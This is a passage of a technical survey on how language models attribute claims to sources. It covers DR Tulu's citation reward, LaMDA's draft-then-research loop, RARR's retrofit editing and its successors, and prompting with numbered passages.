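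DR Tulu also has a separate reward for citations, which starts by splitting the answer into claims. For each claim, a judge gives a recall *r* of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited passages support it fully, partially or not at all. A claim with no citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it does. Precision *p* is 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not, and it is 1 by default for uncited claims. The two combine as follows:

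F1 of a claim = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited passages that exist

Suppose an answer makes three claims. The first has full support, the second has partial support from a relevant passage, and the third needs a citation but has none. Their F1 values are 1, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.56. If all the cited passages exist, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4, or about 0.73.

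This reward is fairly generous. An answer still gets 0.4 if all its citations point to real passages but none of those passages support its claims. The judge also assesses a claim's cited passages together, so adding an unnecessary citation to a good one doesn't lower the reward, though it would lower citation precision as usually defined.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a benchmark of scientific literature questions that grades citation quality, among other things. OpenAI's deep research scored 79.6. However, the citation reward may have contributed little to DR Tulu's improvement. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 steps of the main run, and when they continued one run both with and without it, performance was comparable. They credit the rubrics for the gains.

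This is weaker evidence against citation rewards than it seems, because the agent had already learned to cite by imitating GPT-5, a separate format reward gave credit for including at least one citation, and a comparison of overall performance can miss a change in citation quality. The result does suggest that a citation reward adds little for a model that already cites well. The experiment did not test whether it would help a model that cites poorly.

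Papers from 2026 differ in how much citations count towards the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds up four rewards with fixed weights: 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for the citation quality of each claim and 0.1 for sufficient searching. An agent whose citations went from perfect to worthless would lose 0.2, the same as losing 40% of its rubric score. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes a rubric reward that is the weighted average of a judge's marks for the final answer, so citations count only if one of the criteria covers them.

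Other researchers have computed rewards from citation quality for models that write from a fixed set of documents, but a browsing agent also decides which documents to look for. A judge that is given only the claim and its cited passages, as in DR Tulu's citation reward, cannot detect what the agent found and left out. WebGPT's labellers had the same limitation. DR Tulu's rubrics could in principle help, because the model that writes them is given the searches from several attempts at the same question. If one attempt finds a contrary study, a new criterion can require every answer to mention it. Debate was meant to create the same kind of pressure to include contrary evidence, but the rubrics can do so only if at least one attempt finds the study and the model writing them identifies it as important.

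## Training a dialogue model to research its own draft

LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications), which Google described in January 2022, is a family of models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. It writes a draft before it searches, whereas WebGPT searches first and writes from what it finds. Google designed LaMDA for open-ended conversation, where it is harder to say what needs a source because a good reply may mix facts that someone could look up with an opinion, a joke or an invented detail about the speaker.

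In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) wanted replies that were sensible, interesting, safe, and grounded in known sources. Other researchers had added search results to a dialogue model's input before it drafted a reply. Thoppilan and colleagues kept the drafting step unchanged and added a research step after it, so that training for grounding would not undo their gains in quality and safety. The research step changed the largest model's quality and safety scores very little, and mostly for the better.

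### The research loop

A single model drafts, rates and researches, having learned each task from its own set of examples. It produces a reply in four steps.

1. *Draft.* The model writes several candidate replies and estimates how safe, sensible, specific and interesting each one is. The program discards candidates below a safety threshold and ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting). The top candidate is the draft.
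2. *First query.* Given the conversation and the draft, the model writes "TS", for toolset, followed by a query.
3. *Lookup.* The program sends the query to the toolset and adds the result to the model's input.
4. *Next move.* The model writes again. If its output begins with "TS", the program runs another query. If it begins with "User", the rest goes to the user as the reply.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model addresses the user or reaches a maximum number of queries, which was four in the paper's main example. Suppose the draft gives tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The model queries "Rafael Nadal's age", the toolset returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35", and the model's reply to the user gives his age as 35. Within the query limit, no hand-written rule determines what the model looks up or when it stops.

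The toolset consists of a calculator, a translator and a search system. Every query goes to all three, and the toolset combines their results into a single list. A tool that can't parse the query adds nothing. The search system returns either short facts, like Nadal's age, or snippets of web pages with their URLs. The survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) notes that Google published little about how the search system works. As a result, when the model drops a claim for lack of support, outsiders can't tell whether a better search would have found support for it.

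### What the crowdworkers did

Thoppilan and colleagues first had crowdworkers talk to each other, and found that the workers made well-supported claims more often when they could use the toolset. The researchers then collected examples of people using the toolset to correct the model. The main dataset has 4,000 dialogues, totaling 40,000 turns. Some crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA, and others reviewed earlier conversations turn by turn.

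For each of the model's statements, the crowdworker decided whether it contained a claim that might need an outside source. Two kinds of claim were exempt:

- *Persona claims.* In conversation, the model improvises a character, and nobody can look up whether that character baked three cakes last week. The exemption covers people unknown to the public. A claim about Julius Caesar's date of birth still needs checking.
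- *Common knowledge.* If three crowdworkers all knew a claim to be true, the researchers treated it as common knowledge that the model could state without a search.

If nothing needed checking, the crowdworker marked the statement as good. Otherwise, they ran queries through the same text interface that the model would later use, and could then rewrite the statement to include well-sourced claims. A rewrite that drew on the open web had to include the URLs, either at the end of the message or as links on particular words. Answers from the calculator, and direct answers such as the current time, had no URL.

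A second dataset contains 9,000 turns labeled for whether the model had written a query or a revision correctly. Thoppilan and colleagues used it to train the model to rank its own candidate outputs. The rest of the training is imitation. WebGPT's reward model learned from people's preferences between finished answers, while LaMDA learned from people's edits. Edits are more informative because they show exactly which words to change, but each one requires a person to do the research.

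### Rosalie Gascoigne and Miró

The paper's longest example comes from a conversation in which one of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praised them, favored her later work and added that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. The Miró claim is almost certainly false, though it sounds plausible, because he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

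The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The toolset returned a snippet from an Australian gallery's online collection, which described Gascoigne's artistic life as an inspiration to people who take up art late. The model repeated the query and received another passage from the same page, about her practice of avant-garde ikebana (Japanese flower arrangement) before she turned to sculpture. The final reply to the user described her life course as inspiring, included a question about whether the user knew of her earlier ikebana, and gave the page's URL.

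The new claim would pass the AIS test because the snippet plainly supports it. But neither snippet mentions Miró, so the search did not show that the original claim was false. The model dropped the original claim because nothing in the results supported it, and would presumably also have dropped a true claim if the search had found no support for it.

The model also changed the subject. In small talk this does no harm, because the user never saw the draft and learned something true about Gascoigne. If the user had asked whether she influenced Miró, a sourced remark about flower arrangement would have been useless. A score that measures only whether the final reply is supported can't detect the change of subject. Gao, Dai and colleagues later tested LaMDA's research step as a reviser of given text, a task that includes preserving the original content.

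### What the metrics count

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA on 784 dialogue turns from a collection of conversations about Wikipedia topics. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the majority decided. The paper defines three measures of grounding:

- *Groundedness*: of the replies that make claims about the external world, the share whose claims authoritative external sources can support.
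- *Informativeness*: the same supported replies as a share of all replies. "That's a great idea" makes no claim, so it lowers informativeness and leaves groundedness unchanged.
- *Citation accuracy*: of the replies that make explicit claims about the external world, leaving out well-known facts such as that horses have four legs, the share that cite the URLs of their sources.

The largest model reached 73.2% groundedness and 65% citation accuracy. It remained far behind crowdworkers who could use the search tools, although those crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies. It was more informative than crowdworkers who didn't have the tools.

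The name "citation accuracy" is misleading because the metric measures how often the model cites a page, not whether the page supports the claim. Thoppilan and colleagues explain the 65% as the share of replies that included a URL when one was required. Suppose ten replies need a source, seven give a URL, and four of those URLs lead to pages that support the reply. Citation accuracy is 70%, but only 40% of the replies have a citation that supports them.

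Groundedness is closer to a test of factual accuracy than to a test of attribution. The instructions required raters to check every factual claim with their own search tool and to fail a reply if they could not open its link, but not to check whether the linked page supported the claim. A reply could therefore count as grounded because the rater found a supporting page, even if the model had cited an irrelevant one or none. Asked what WWE stands for, LaMDA correctly answered "World Wrestling Entertainment" without a source. That reply is grounded, but it fails the first condition of AIS, which requires the system to supply the evidence.

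### How much the research step added

The paper also gives results for the 137-billion-parameter model at each stage of training, so readers can separate the effect of research from that of the earlier fine-tuning. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of all replies that make factual claims, and subtracting informativeness from that gives the share whose claims lack support.

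| Training stage | Groundedness (%) | Informativeness (%) | Replies with factual claims (%) | Replies with unsupported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 57.9 | 41.3 | 71 | 30 |
| Plus quality and safety | 67.9 | 50.5 | 74 | 24 |
| Plus research (LaMDA) | 73.2 | 62.3 | 85 | 23 |

Groundedness rose 15.3 points, and 10 of those points came before the model had learned to search. One likely reason is that the crowdworkers who rated quality had instructions to mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense. Ranking drafts by sensibleness would then remove some falsehoods, at least those a crowdworker could recognise without looking anything up.

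The research step added 5.3 points. With several hundred replies behind each figure, this is only just larger than chance could easily produce. The 11.8-point gain in informativeness is much less likely to be due to chance. The results suggest that research mainly led the model to state more facts that raters could confirm. It hardly changed the share of replies with an unsupported claim, which stayed at nearly one in four. This fits the training data, in which people rewrote replies to include well-sourced claims. However, the totals can't show how many errors the model corrected or introduced.

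Model size also affected groundedness. With full training and access to search, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.6%, well below the 73.2% of the 137-billion-parameter model with the same training. It still scored higher than the larger model with pre-training only, which reached 57.9%.

### Where the method breaks down

When a URL comes at the end of a message, the reader has to guess which part it supports. In one example, a user asked how long pickling takes. LaMDA replied that it fermented its own pickles for "a few days to a few hours", usually a couple of hours if it planned to use them the next day, and linked to a recipe. The link suggests that the recipe supports these times, but LaMDA was describing the habits of an invented cook. Under the persona exemption, such a statement may not need a source, even though a reader will take it as advice. Links on particular words, which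 were optional in the training data, would reduce the ambiguity.

A citation can also accompany a wrong answer. LaMDA gave the correct total when a user asked for the sum of two large numbers. But when the user asked how many apples remain if someone has 184,624 and gives away 18,371, LaMDA answered six and cited a page on a question-and-answer site. The correct answer is 166,253. The toolset's calculator can handle a plain sum but not a word problem, and the search system apparently found a similar question with smaller numbers. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

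The model also cannot be relied on to check every claim. In a conversation about Yuri Gagarin, it twice resisted the suggestion that he had landed on the moon, then stated that he had brought back rock samples from it. When Thoppilan and colleagues set LaMDA up to play Mount Everest and teach facts about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to known sources. As a music recommender, it gave a broken link in about 7% of replies.

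Drafting first limits what the research can find. In the Gascoigne example, the queries came from the draft's claim about Miró rather than the user's question about her sculptures. Such research is good at catching errors in the draft, but it isn't aimed at finding important information the draft leaves out. A system that searches from the question, as WebGPT does, is more likely to find that information.

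LaMDA learns this behaviour from people who research and rewrite its replies. Thoppilan and colleagues describe collecting such data as expensive, slow and complex, but stress that they needed little, since all the fine-tuning data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. A developer who wants different behaviour, such as a link for every claim or a plain statement that the search found nothing, has to collect new examples of people doing it.

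### From LaMDA to Gemini

Google built its chatbot Bard on LaMDA. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced that Bard would start with a much smaller, "lightweight" version of the model. He wrote that Bard drew on information from the web but did not explain how, so it is unclear whether it used LaMDA's research loop. When Google opened Bard to the public, it promised newer models over time in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. According to its *Release Notes* (2026), Google released a version of Bard with the Gemini Pro model in December 2023 and renamed the product Gemini in February 2024.

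Google later added two features to Bard that address problems LaMDA had. In May 2023, it added numbers to responses that link a source to the matching section of text, so a link no longer has to cover the whole reply. In September 2023, it added a button that checks a finished response against Google Search. Like LaMDA's research step, this check starts from text the model has already written, but it runs only when the user asks and highlights statements instead of rewriting them. Google warned that the links this check adds do not imply that those sources informed the response.

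In March 2026, Google's help page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* still described the check. A green highlight meant that Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found either content likely to be different or nothing relevant, and users had to click to learn which. LaMDA's loop also failed to separate these two cases when it dropped the claim about Miró. By October 2026, the help page was called *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and no longer mentioned the check. It describes a Sources button, which appears on some responses and opens links that may include content "related to parts of" the response, but that content need not support it.

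## Revising finished text to fit retrieved evidence

LaMDA learned to research its drafts from thousands of dialogues that people had corrected by hand. RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), which Google researchers described in October 2022, needs no such data and works on text from any model. It searches the web for evidence about a finished passage, changes what the evidence contradicts, and returns the revised passage with an *attribution report* of up to five evidence snippets. Gao, Dai and colleagues built nearly all of it by prompting a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM with a few worked examples for each task.

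RARR argues that language models have become good at deciding what an answer should cover and how to present it, but often fail to recall particular facts, so an editor should correct the facts and leave everything else alone.

### Questions, searches and edits

RARR handles a passage in five steps.

1. *Questions.* PaLM writes questions about everything in the passage that needs checking. The program does this three times and merges the lists, since a single attempt may miss something.
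2. *Search.* For each question, the program gets five web pages from Google Search and slides a window of four sentences along each page to produce candidate snippets. A smaller model scores how relevant each snippet is to the question, and the program keeps only the best one.
3. *Agreement test.* PaLM reads the passage, one question and its snippet. It writes down the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then judges whether they agree.
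4. *Edit.* If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words that need changing and rewrites the passage. The program rejects any rewrite that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. If they agree, the passage stays as it is. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every question, each time starting from the latest version.
5. *Report.* The program selects at most five snippets to accompany the final text.

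In one of the worked examples in the prompts, the original passage says that the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, about every 45 minutes during sleep, that this prevents a buildup of mucus, and that it is called the nasal cycle. One of the four questions is how often the nostrils switch. The snippet for that question gives an average of about two hours, from a small study published in 2016. Because the two answers disagree, the edit replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours" and keeps every other word.

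The researchers wrote this example to show PaLM what to do, so it isn't a measured result. A strict rater could also fail the corrected sentence on the AIS test, because the sentence is still about sleep, while the snippet gives a general average and never mentions sleep.

To choose the snippets for the report, the program tries every set *A* of up to five and keeps the one with the highest coverage:

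coverage(*A*) = sum over questions *q* of [ maximum over snippets *e* in *A* of relevance(*q*, *e*) ]

A snippet relevant to three questions can therefore replace three narrower snippets. The formula scores relevance but does not check for support, so the report can include a snippet that contradicts a sentence RARR failed to correct.

### Measuring what an edit preserves

The first of the two parts of the *preservation* score that Gao, Dai and colleagues paired with attribution measures intent. A rater judges whether the revision keeps the original's intent completely, somewhat or not at all. "Completely" scores 1, and the other answers score 0. Raters compare the type and amount of information and ignore differences in factual detail. For example, a revision that gives a different figure for the budget of Britain's health service keeps the intent, but one that gives the number of members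 in the upper house of India's parliament instead of the lower house does not.

The other part is similarity in wording, which uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For an original *x* and a revision *y*:

similarity(*x*, *y*) = 1 − distance(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), or 0 if that is negative

preservation(*x*, *y*) = intent(*x*, *y*) × similarity(*x*, *y*)

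Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" in a 170-character passage takes seven character edits. The similarity is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96, and the preservation score is the same if the rater judges that the intent is unchanged.

The researchers combined attribution *A* and preservation *P* in a harmonic mean, 2*AP* / (*A* + *P*), which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. On PaLM's answers to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, RARR reached an attribution of 43.4 and a preservation of 83.1:

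2 × 43.4 × 83.1 / (43.4 + 83.1) = 57.0

An ordinary average would have been 63.3. Comparing the score with that of the unedited answers is more revealing. With the evidence RARR found for them, the unedited answers had an attribution score of 35.4 and, by definition, a preservation score of 100, which gives a combined score of 52.3. Editing therefore raised the combined score by 4.7 points.

### RARR, EFEC and LaMDA as editors

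Gao, Dai and colleagues compared three editors, RARR, EFEC and LaMDA, on 150 passages of each of three kinds: PaLM's factual answers, PaLM's reasoning chains for multi-step yes/no questions (the StrategyQA dataset), and LaMDA's replies in question-and-answer conversations (the QReCC dataset). EFEC, a smaller 2021 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, received the evidence that RARR's search had found. LaMDA ran its own research step with the given passage in place of its draft, so its evidence and its scores before editing differed from those of the other two.

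All scores in the table except similarity are percentages based on human ratings. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what the same passages would have scored without edits.

| Passages | Editor | AIS before → after | Intent kept | Similarity | Preservation | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean, no edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 39.1 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 52.3 |
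| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning chains | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 39.4 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 84.6 | 45.9 | 39.4 |
| Conversations | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 12.0 | 16.6 | 27.6 |
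| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 41.5 | 23.3 |

RARR is the only editor that did better than no editing on all three kinds of passage. But EFEC produced the best-attributed text on all three, largely because it tended to condense a passage into one sentence or drop the later sentences, and one sentence is easier to support than several. EFEC had been trained only on single sentences.

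RARR, EFEC and LaMDA revised a passage about an Indian pay commission in different ways. The original names the judge who led the commission and states that it began in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR found a page with the date of the report and changed 2016 to 2015. EFEC kept only the commission's 2014 start, which its evidence fully supports. LaMDA replaced the passage with a remark, beginning "I heard", about a recommended rise in minimum pay. Raters gave that remark zero for both attribution and preservation.

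LaMDA scored low on preservation because it was trained to produce a good next reply in a conversation, which can differ in style and topic from the draft. Its input also has to start with a user's turn, so the researchers had to invent an opening line, "Tell me something interesting," for the passages that were not from conversations. That artificial set-up can't be the whole explanation, though, because LaMDA's preservation score was even lower on the conversations, which included real dialogue.

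Gao, Dai and colleagues consider this comparison unequal because LaMDA was not trained to preserve a given text. They present the results mainly as evidence that earlier systems were not designed for this task. They also acknowledge that a developer might reasonably give up preservation for better attribution in dialogue, where many different replies would be acceptable.

After RARR's revision, raters found support for well under half of the sentences in the factual answers and for less than a third in the other two sets. A reader who sees five snippets beside such a text could easily assume that they cover all of it. The paper recommends marking the sentences that remain unsupported, which the automatic scores could help identify.

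To roughly test whether the edits made the text more accurate, the researchers gave PaLM each revised passage and had it extract a short answer to the original question. Accuracy rose by about 5% on the factual questions. On the yes/no questions, it fell for every editor, by up to 2.6%.

### What each part contributes

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of RARR to see what each contributed. They scored these versions automatically, using auto-AIS instead of human ratings and similarity instead of full preservation, so the harmonic means are higher than those above and can't be compared with them.

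| Version | Factual answers | Reasoning chains | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 68.1 | 60.0 | 43.1 |
| No agreement test | 62.8 | 60.0 | 41.2 |
| Whole passage as the search query | 63.8 | 46.4 | 34.0 |
| Each sentence as a search query | 67.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 |

Without the agreement test, PaLM edits the passage to fit every snippet, relevant or not. One passage said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned a general page that described ships' ballast water as a major route for non-native species but didn't mention the starfish, and PaLM changed the passage to say that ballast water had brought the starfish there. With the test, RARR edits the passage only when it finds a disagreement. Later designs also separate finding faults from repairing them, as in *FactCorrector* (2026), where a critic model writes feedback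 and a refine model corrects the answer.

Searching with the whole passage retrieves pages about its general topic and misses the details that need checking. On two of the three sets, searching with single sentences seems to do about as well as searching with questions. Scores from repeated runs of RARR on the factual answers had a standard deviation of 1.0, so small differences mean little. But sentence queries work best when a web page has similar wording, and many of PaLM's factual answers read like Wikipedia. With Wikipedia excluded from the search results, the score on factual answers fell from 67.8 to 60.3 with sentence queries and from 68.1 to 64.3 with questions.

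Sentence queries also tend to retrieve pages that agree with the text, whether or not it is correct. In the example about American peaches, the sentence query retrieved the article that repeated the outdated claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" retrieved the newer one. The neutral question scores lower, even though it leads to a correction, because RARR has to edit the passage, which reduces preservation.

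The editor needs a stronger model than the question writer does. Using a 62-billion-parameter PaLM only to write the questions lowered the score on factual answers from 68.1 to 67.4, while using it for every step lowered the score to 64.4. Replacing PaLM with GPT-3 raised the score slightly, to 68.5.

To estimate how much improvement was still possible, the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. The edited answers scored 88 for preservation and 100 for attribution, a harmonic mean of 93.6. The researchers were judging their own work on a small sample, but the result suggests that full attribution rarely requires a heavy rewrite.

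Much of RARR's shortfall seems to come from the search. RARR's questions covered everything in over 80% of the 40 passages checked. The search worked well for distinct people, films and events but poorly for general statements such as "Video games require electricity", because few web pages state such obvious facts. Names and numbers were also the easiest to edit. For example, RARR correctly changed the writer of the song "If She Knew What She Wants" from Henry Roth to Jules Shear.

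### Where the edits go wrong

RARR sometimes treats irrelevant evidence as a contradiction. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. RARR changed NBC to MeTV and kept the original dates, which made the sentence false. The agreement test didn't prevent this, because the two texts do give different answers about which channel shows the series.

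A correct edit can also make the surrounding argument inconsistent. One reasoning chain, on whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, stated that he has five fingers and concluded that one hand is enough. RARR found a page giving him four fingers and corrected the number, but left the conclusion unchanged. The revised chain is better attributed than the original but contradicts itself. RARR checks one question at a time and has no step for checking whether the rest of the passage still follows. This may partly explain why accuracy on the yes/no questions fell.

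Conflicting sources cause a related problem. RARR treats a claim as attributed if any source supports it, even if others contradict it. It also edits in sequence, so if two similar questions lead to snippets that disagree, the later edit can overwrite the earlier one. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) criticises correction systems more generally for relying on a single retrieval channel, which exposes revisions to that channel's bias and gaps.

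RARR barely changed attribution on news summaries, where Auto-AIS went from 18.3 to 16.9, or on PaLM's answers to ELI5 questions, where it went from 18.5 to 18.9. It kept over 90% of the wording of both. News summaries often concern little-known people, and a search for where "John Doe" lives can return results about someone else with the same name. ELI5 answers contain many opinions, and some rest on a false premise and need a complete rewrite, which RARR's limit on large edits prevents. EFEC and LaMDA roughly doubled the attribution scores of the ELI5 answers but kept less than a third of the wording.

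### Later editors

The most direct successor to RARR is FIDES, which Yan, Chen and colleagues present in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (September 2025). They argue that RARR's questions are sometimes irrelevant and miss facts that need evidence. For an answer about Mount Rainier, RARR-style questions included one about the mountain's height, which the answer didn't mention, but none about why it is so dangerous.

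FIDES uses the individual facts in an answer as search queries. To extract them, a language model splits the answer into sentences, replaces pronouns with names, and splits each sentence into single facts. Replacing the pronoun turns "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" into a sentence about Mount Rainier. The checking and editing follow RARR. Finally, FIDES groups the retrieved snippets by sentence, so a sentence that combines two facts can have two sources.

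Yan and colleagues score recall with auto-AIS and add a precision score, the share of the evidence text, by length, that supports at least one sentence of the answer. The table gives their results on 150 questions per dataset, using GPT-3.5 for every step. They reran RARR because its original test sets weren't available to them.

| Dataset | RARR recall, before → after editing | FIDES recall, before → after editing | RARR, harmonic mean of recall and precision | FIDES, harmonic mean of recall and precision |
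|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.619 → 0.645 | 0.801 → 0.799 | 0.631 | 0.829 |
| Mintaka | 0.539 → 0.624 | 0.671 → 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.752 |
| Natural Questions | 0.508 → 0.556 | 0.665 → 0.681 | 0.534 | 0.714 |
| StrategyQA | 0.281 → 0.325 | 0.479 → 0.490 | 0.308 | 0.527 |
| HotpotQA | 0.384 → 0.519 | 0.608 → 0.617 | 0.466 | 0.644 |

FIDES was already well ahead before either system edited anything, and its edits added very little, so its advantage lies in finding and arranging evidence. Some of that advantage probably comes from the grouping, which lets the entailment model check a sentence against two snippets together and accept it even if neither supports it alone. The queries also matter. Searching with questions instead of facts, while keeping the grouping, lowered the harmonic mean on Natural Questions from 0.714 to 0.602.

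That second result is hard to interpret. Searching with the claim itself is similar to the sentence queries that RARR's developers tried, which they found favoured pages that repeat the claim. A claim backed by such a page scores well on Auto-AIS whether or not it is true. Yan and colleagues measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor preservation, so we can't tell from their results how much of FIDES's gain comes from better research and how much from finding pages that repeat the claim. On a stricter measure that gives each answer a single pass or fail, FIDES scored 50% on Natural Questions and 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several places.

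*Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier approach that rewrites the whole answer instead of making small edits. The system checks each sentence of an answer against Wikipedia passages. If a language model flags any sentence as wrong, the chatbot writes a new answer with the relevant passages and the flagged claims in its input. This repeats until every sentence passes or the system reaches a limit. Rewriting could in principle avoid the Homer Simpson problem, because a new answer can change its conclusion along with its facts, but nothing prevents it from also changing the parts that were right.

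On 2,000 questions from HaluEval, which tests whether models can tell correct answers from invented ones, ChatGPT alone scored 63.40%. Retrieving documents before answering lowered the score to 61.35%, while the best version of the check-and-rewrite method scored 69.45%. That is a clear gain over retrieving first, but only 0.9 points more than prompting ChatGPT to reason step by step (68.55%), a difference that could be chance with 2,000 questions.

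Sometimes the text is fine and only the citation is wrong. In *CiteFix*, Amazon researchers Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) audited a system that answers from retrieved documents and cites them as it writes. For one of the system's language models, about 80% of the facts that readers could not verify from the cited document appeared in another retrieved document. CiteFix therefore changes only the citations. It splits the answer at each citation, compares each piece with all the retrieved documents, and cites the most similar ones, keeping the number of citations the same.

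The comparison can be simple. Counting shared words, with a small bonus for documents relevant to the question, raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to the original and took about 0.015 seconds per fact. A fine-tuned similarity model raised it by 13.7% and took 0.389 seconds. Having a language model choose the citation raised it by only 7% and took 1.6 seconds.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested on just 50 questions and published only relative changes, so the size of these gains is uncertain. The word-counting version of CiteFix lowered the share of correct citations for a newer model that already cited well. CiteFix also always cites the closest match, so it gives an invented fact the citation that looks most convincing.

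### When no evidence turns up

RARR tends to keep claims that it can't attribute, because its editor changes a claim only when the retrieved evidence contradicts it. Some of these claims need no source, such as the remark about video games, but others are fabricated and should be removed. LaMDA, by contrast, dropped the claim about Miró because no search result mentioned it.

Newer models can show the same pattern as RARR. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined final answers from two models with access to tools. One, a Qwen model, made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 cases. It repaired all 33 when given evidence that ruled the claim out, but changed none when given a response with no information. An editor that acts on missing evidence must first distinguish it from contradiction. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which finds deep research agents unreliable at revising reports over several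 turns, uses a judge that makes this distinction by labelling each claim as supported, insufficient or contradictory.

The simplest response to an unsupported claim is to delete it. In *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, the writing model must tag each claim with its evidence, such as a line in an experiment's log or a cited paper. A checking program drops any claim whose tag is "unsourced" or malformed. For claims about other papers, a language model also judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports them. Dropping every unsourced claim would also remove true statements that need no evidence, unless the system exempts them.

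RARR's metric gives an editor no reason to delete anything. Suppose a passage has four sentences of equal length, two of them supported. Unedited, it scores 50 for attribution and 100 for preservation, a harmonic mean of 66.7. Deleting the two unsupported sentences raises attribution to 100 but lowers preservation to 50, so the mean stays at 66.7. If the rater decides that the shorter passage no longer completely keeps the original intent, the score is zero. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting how many claims gained support and whether the supported substance of the original survived. Under that scheme, deleting a supported claim hurts the editor's results, but deleting an unsupported one does not.

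Instead of deleting a claim, an editor can make it vaguer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The model reviews its own answer, and if its confidence in a claim is below a set threshold, it removes the claim or makes it less specific. "The bridge opened in March 1932" might become "the bridge opened in the early 1930s". The model relies on its own confidence and doesn't search for evidence, so the new claim may be safer but still not attributable to a source.

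Hedges are also easy to lose in later editing. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models cautious, human-approved paragraphs and the underlying data, and asked for a more polished version. All 45 revisions made claims stronger than the evidence allowed, and one of the models, GPT-4o mini, added 54 superlatives. Rules that tied the revision to the evidence reduced the problem substantially, but one model still removed hedges in 29 instances and the other in 11. A system that polishes its text after checking it against sources therefore needs to check it again.

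## Writing the answer and its citations together

The most common way to produce a cited answer takes one pass, whereas RARR and its successors need a second pass over every answer. A program retrieves passages with an ordinary search, numbers them and puts them in the model's input, and the model includes the numbers as it writes its answer. WebGPT's final writing step already worked this way, but its model also had to collect the quotations itself.

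### Numbered passages in the prompt

A constructed prompt shows the format:

> Answer the question using only the passages below. End each sentence with the number, in brackets, of every passage that supports it.
>
> Passage 1, "Sydney Harbour Bridge": Work on the bridge began in 1923. It opened on 19 March 1932.
>
> Passage 2, "Dorman Long": The English firm Dorman Long built the Sydney Harbour Bridge under a contract signed in 1924.
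>
> Passage 3, "Sydney Opera House": The opera house opened in 1973.
>
> Question: Who built the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and when did it open?

A good answer would be:

> The English firm Dorman Long built the Sydney Harbour Bridge (2). It opened in March 1932 (1).

The model predicts the 2 in this answer the same way it predicts any other word fragment. Nothing in the program connects it to passage 2. The model writes the right number because its training, the instruction and any worked examples in the prompt have made that number likely. It could also write 3, or a 7 that matches no passage, or no number at all. A simple check that the numbered passage exists would catch the 7 but not the 3.

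The habit of citing passages is separate from the ability to use them. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, could copy facts from the passages in its input but often cited the wrong passage or none. Its citation recall on ambiguous factual questions was 10.6%. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, reached 51.1%, although its answers were only slightly more correct.

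### What prompting achieved on ALCE

ALCE's first results, from 2023, show how well models cited when a developer only prompted them. The benchmark takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

- *ASQA* has ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers. The US "broke away from England" in 1776 if the question means the declaration of independence, and in 1783 if it means the peace treaty.
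- *QAMPARI* has questions whose answer is a list, such as the films in which Gong Li appears.
- *ELI5* has the "explain it simply" questions that WebGPT also used.

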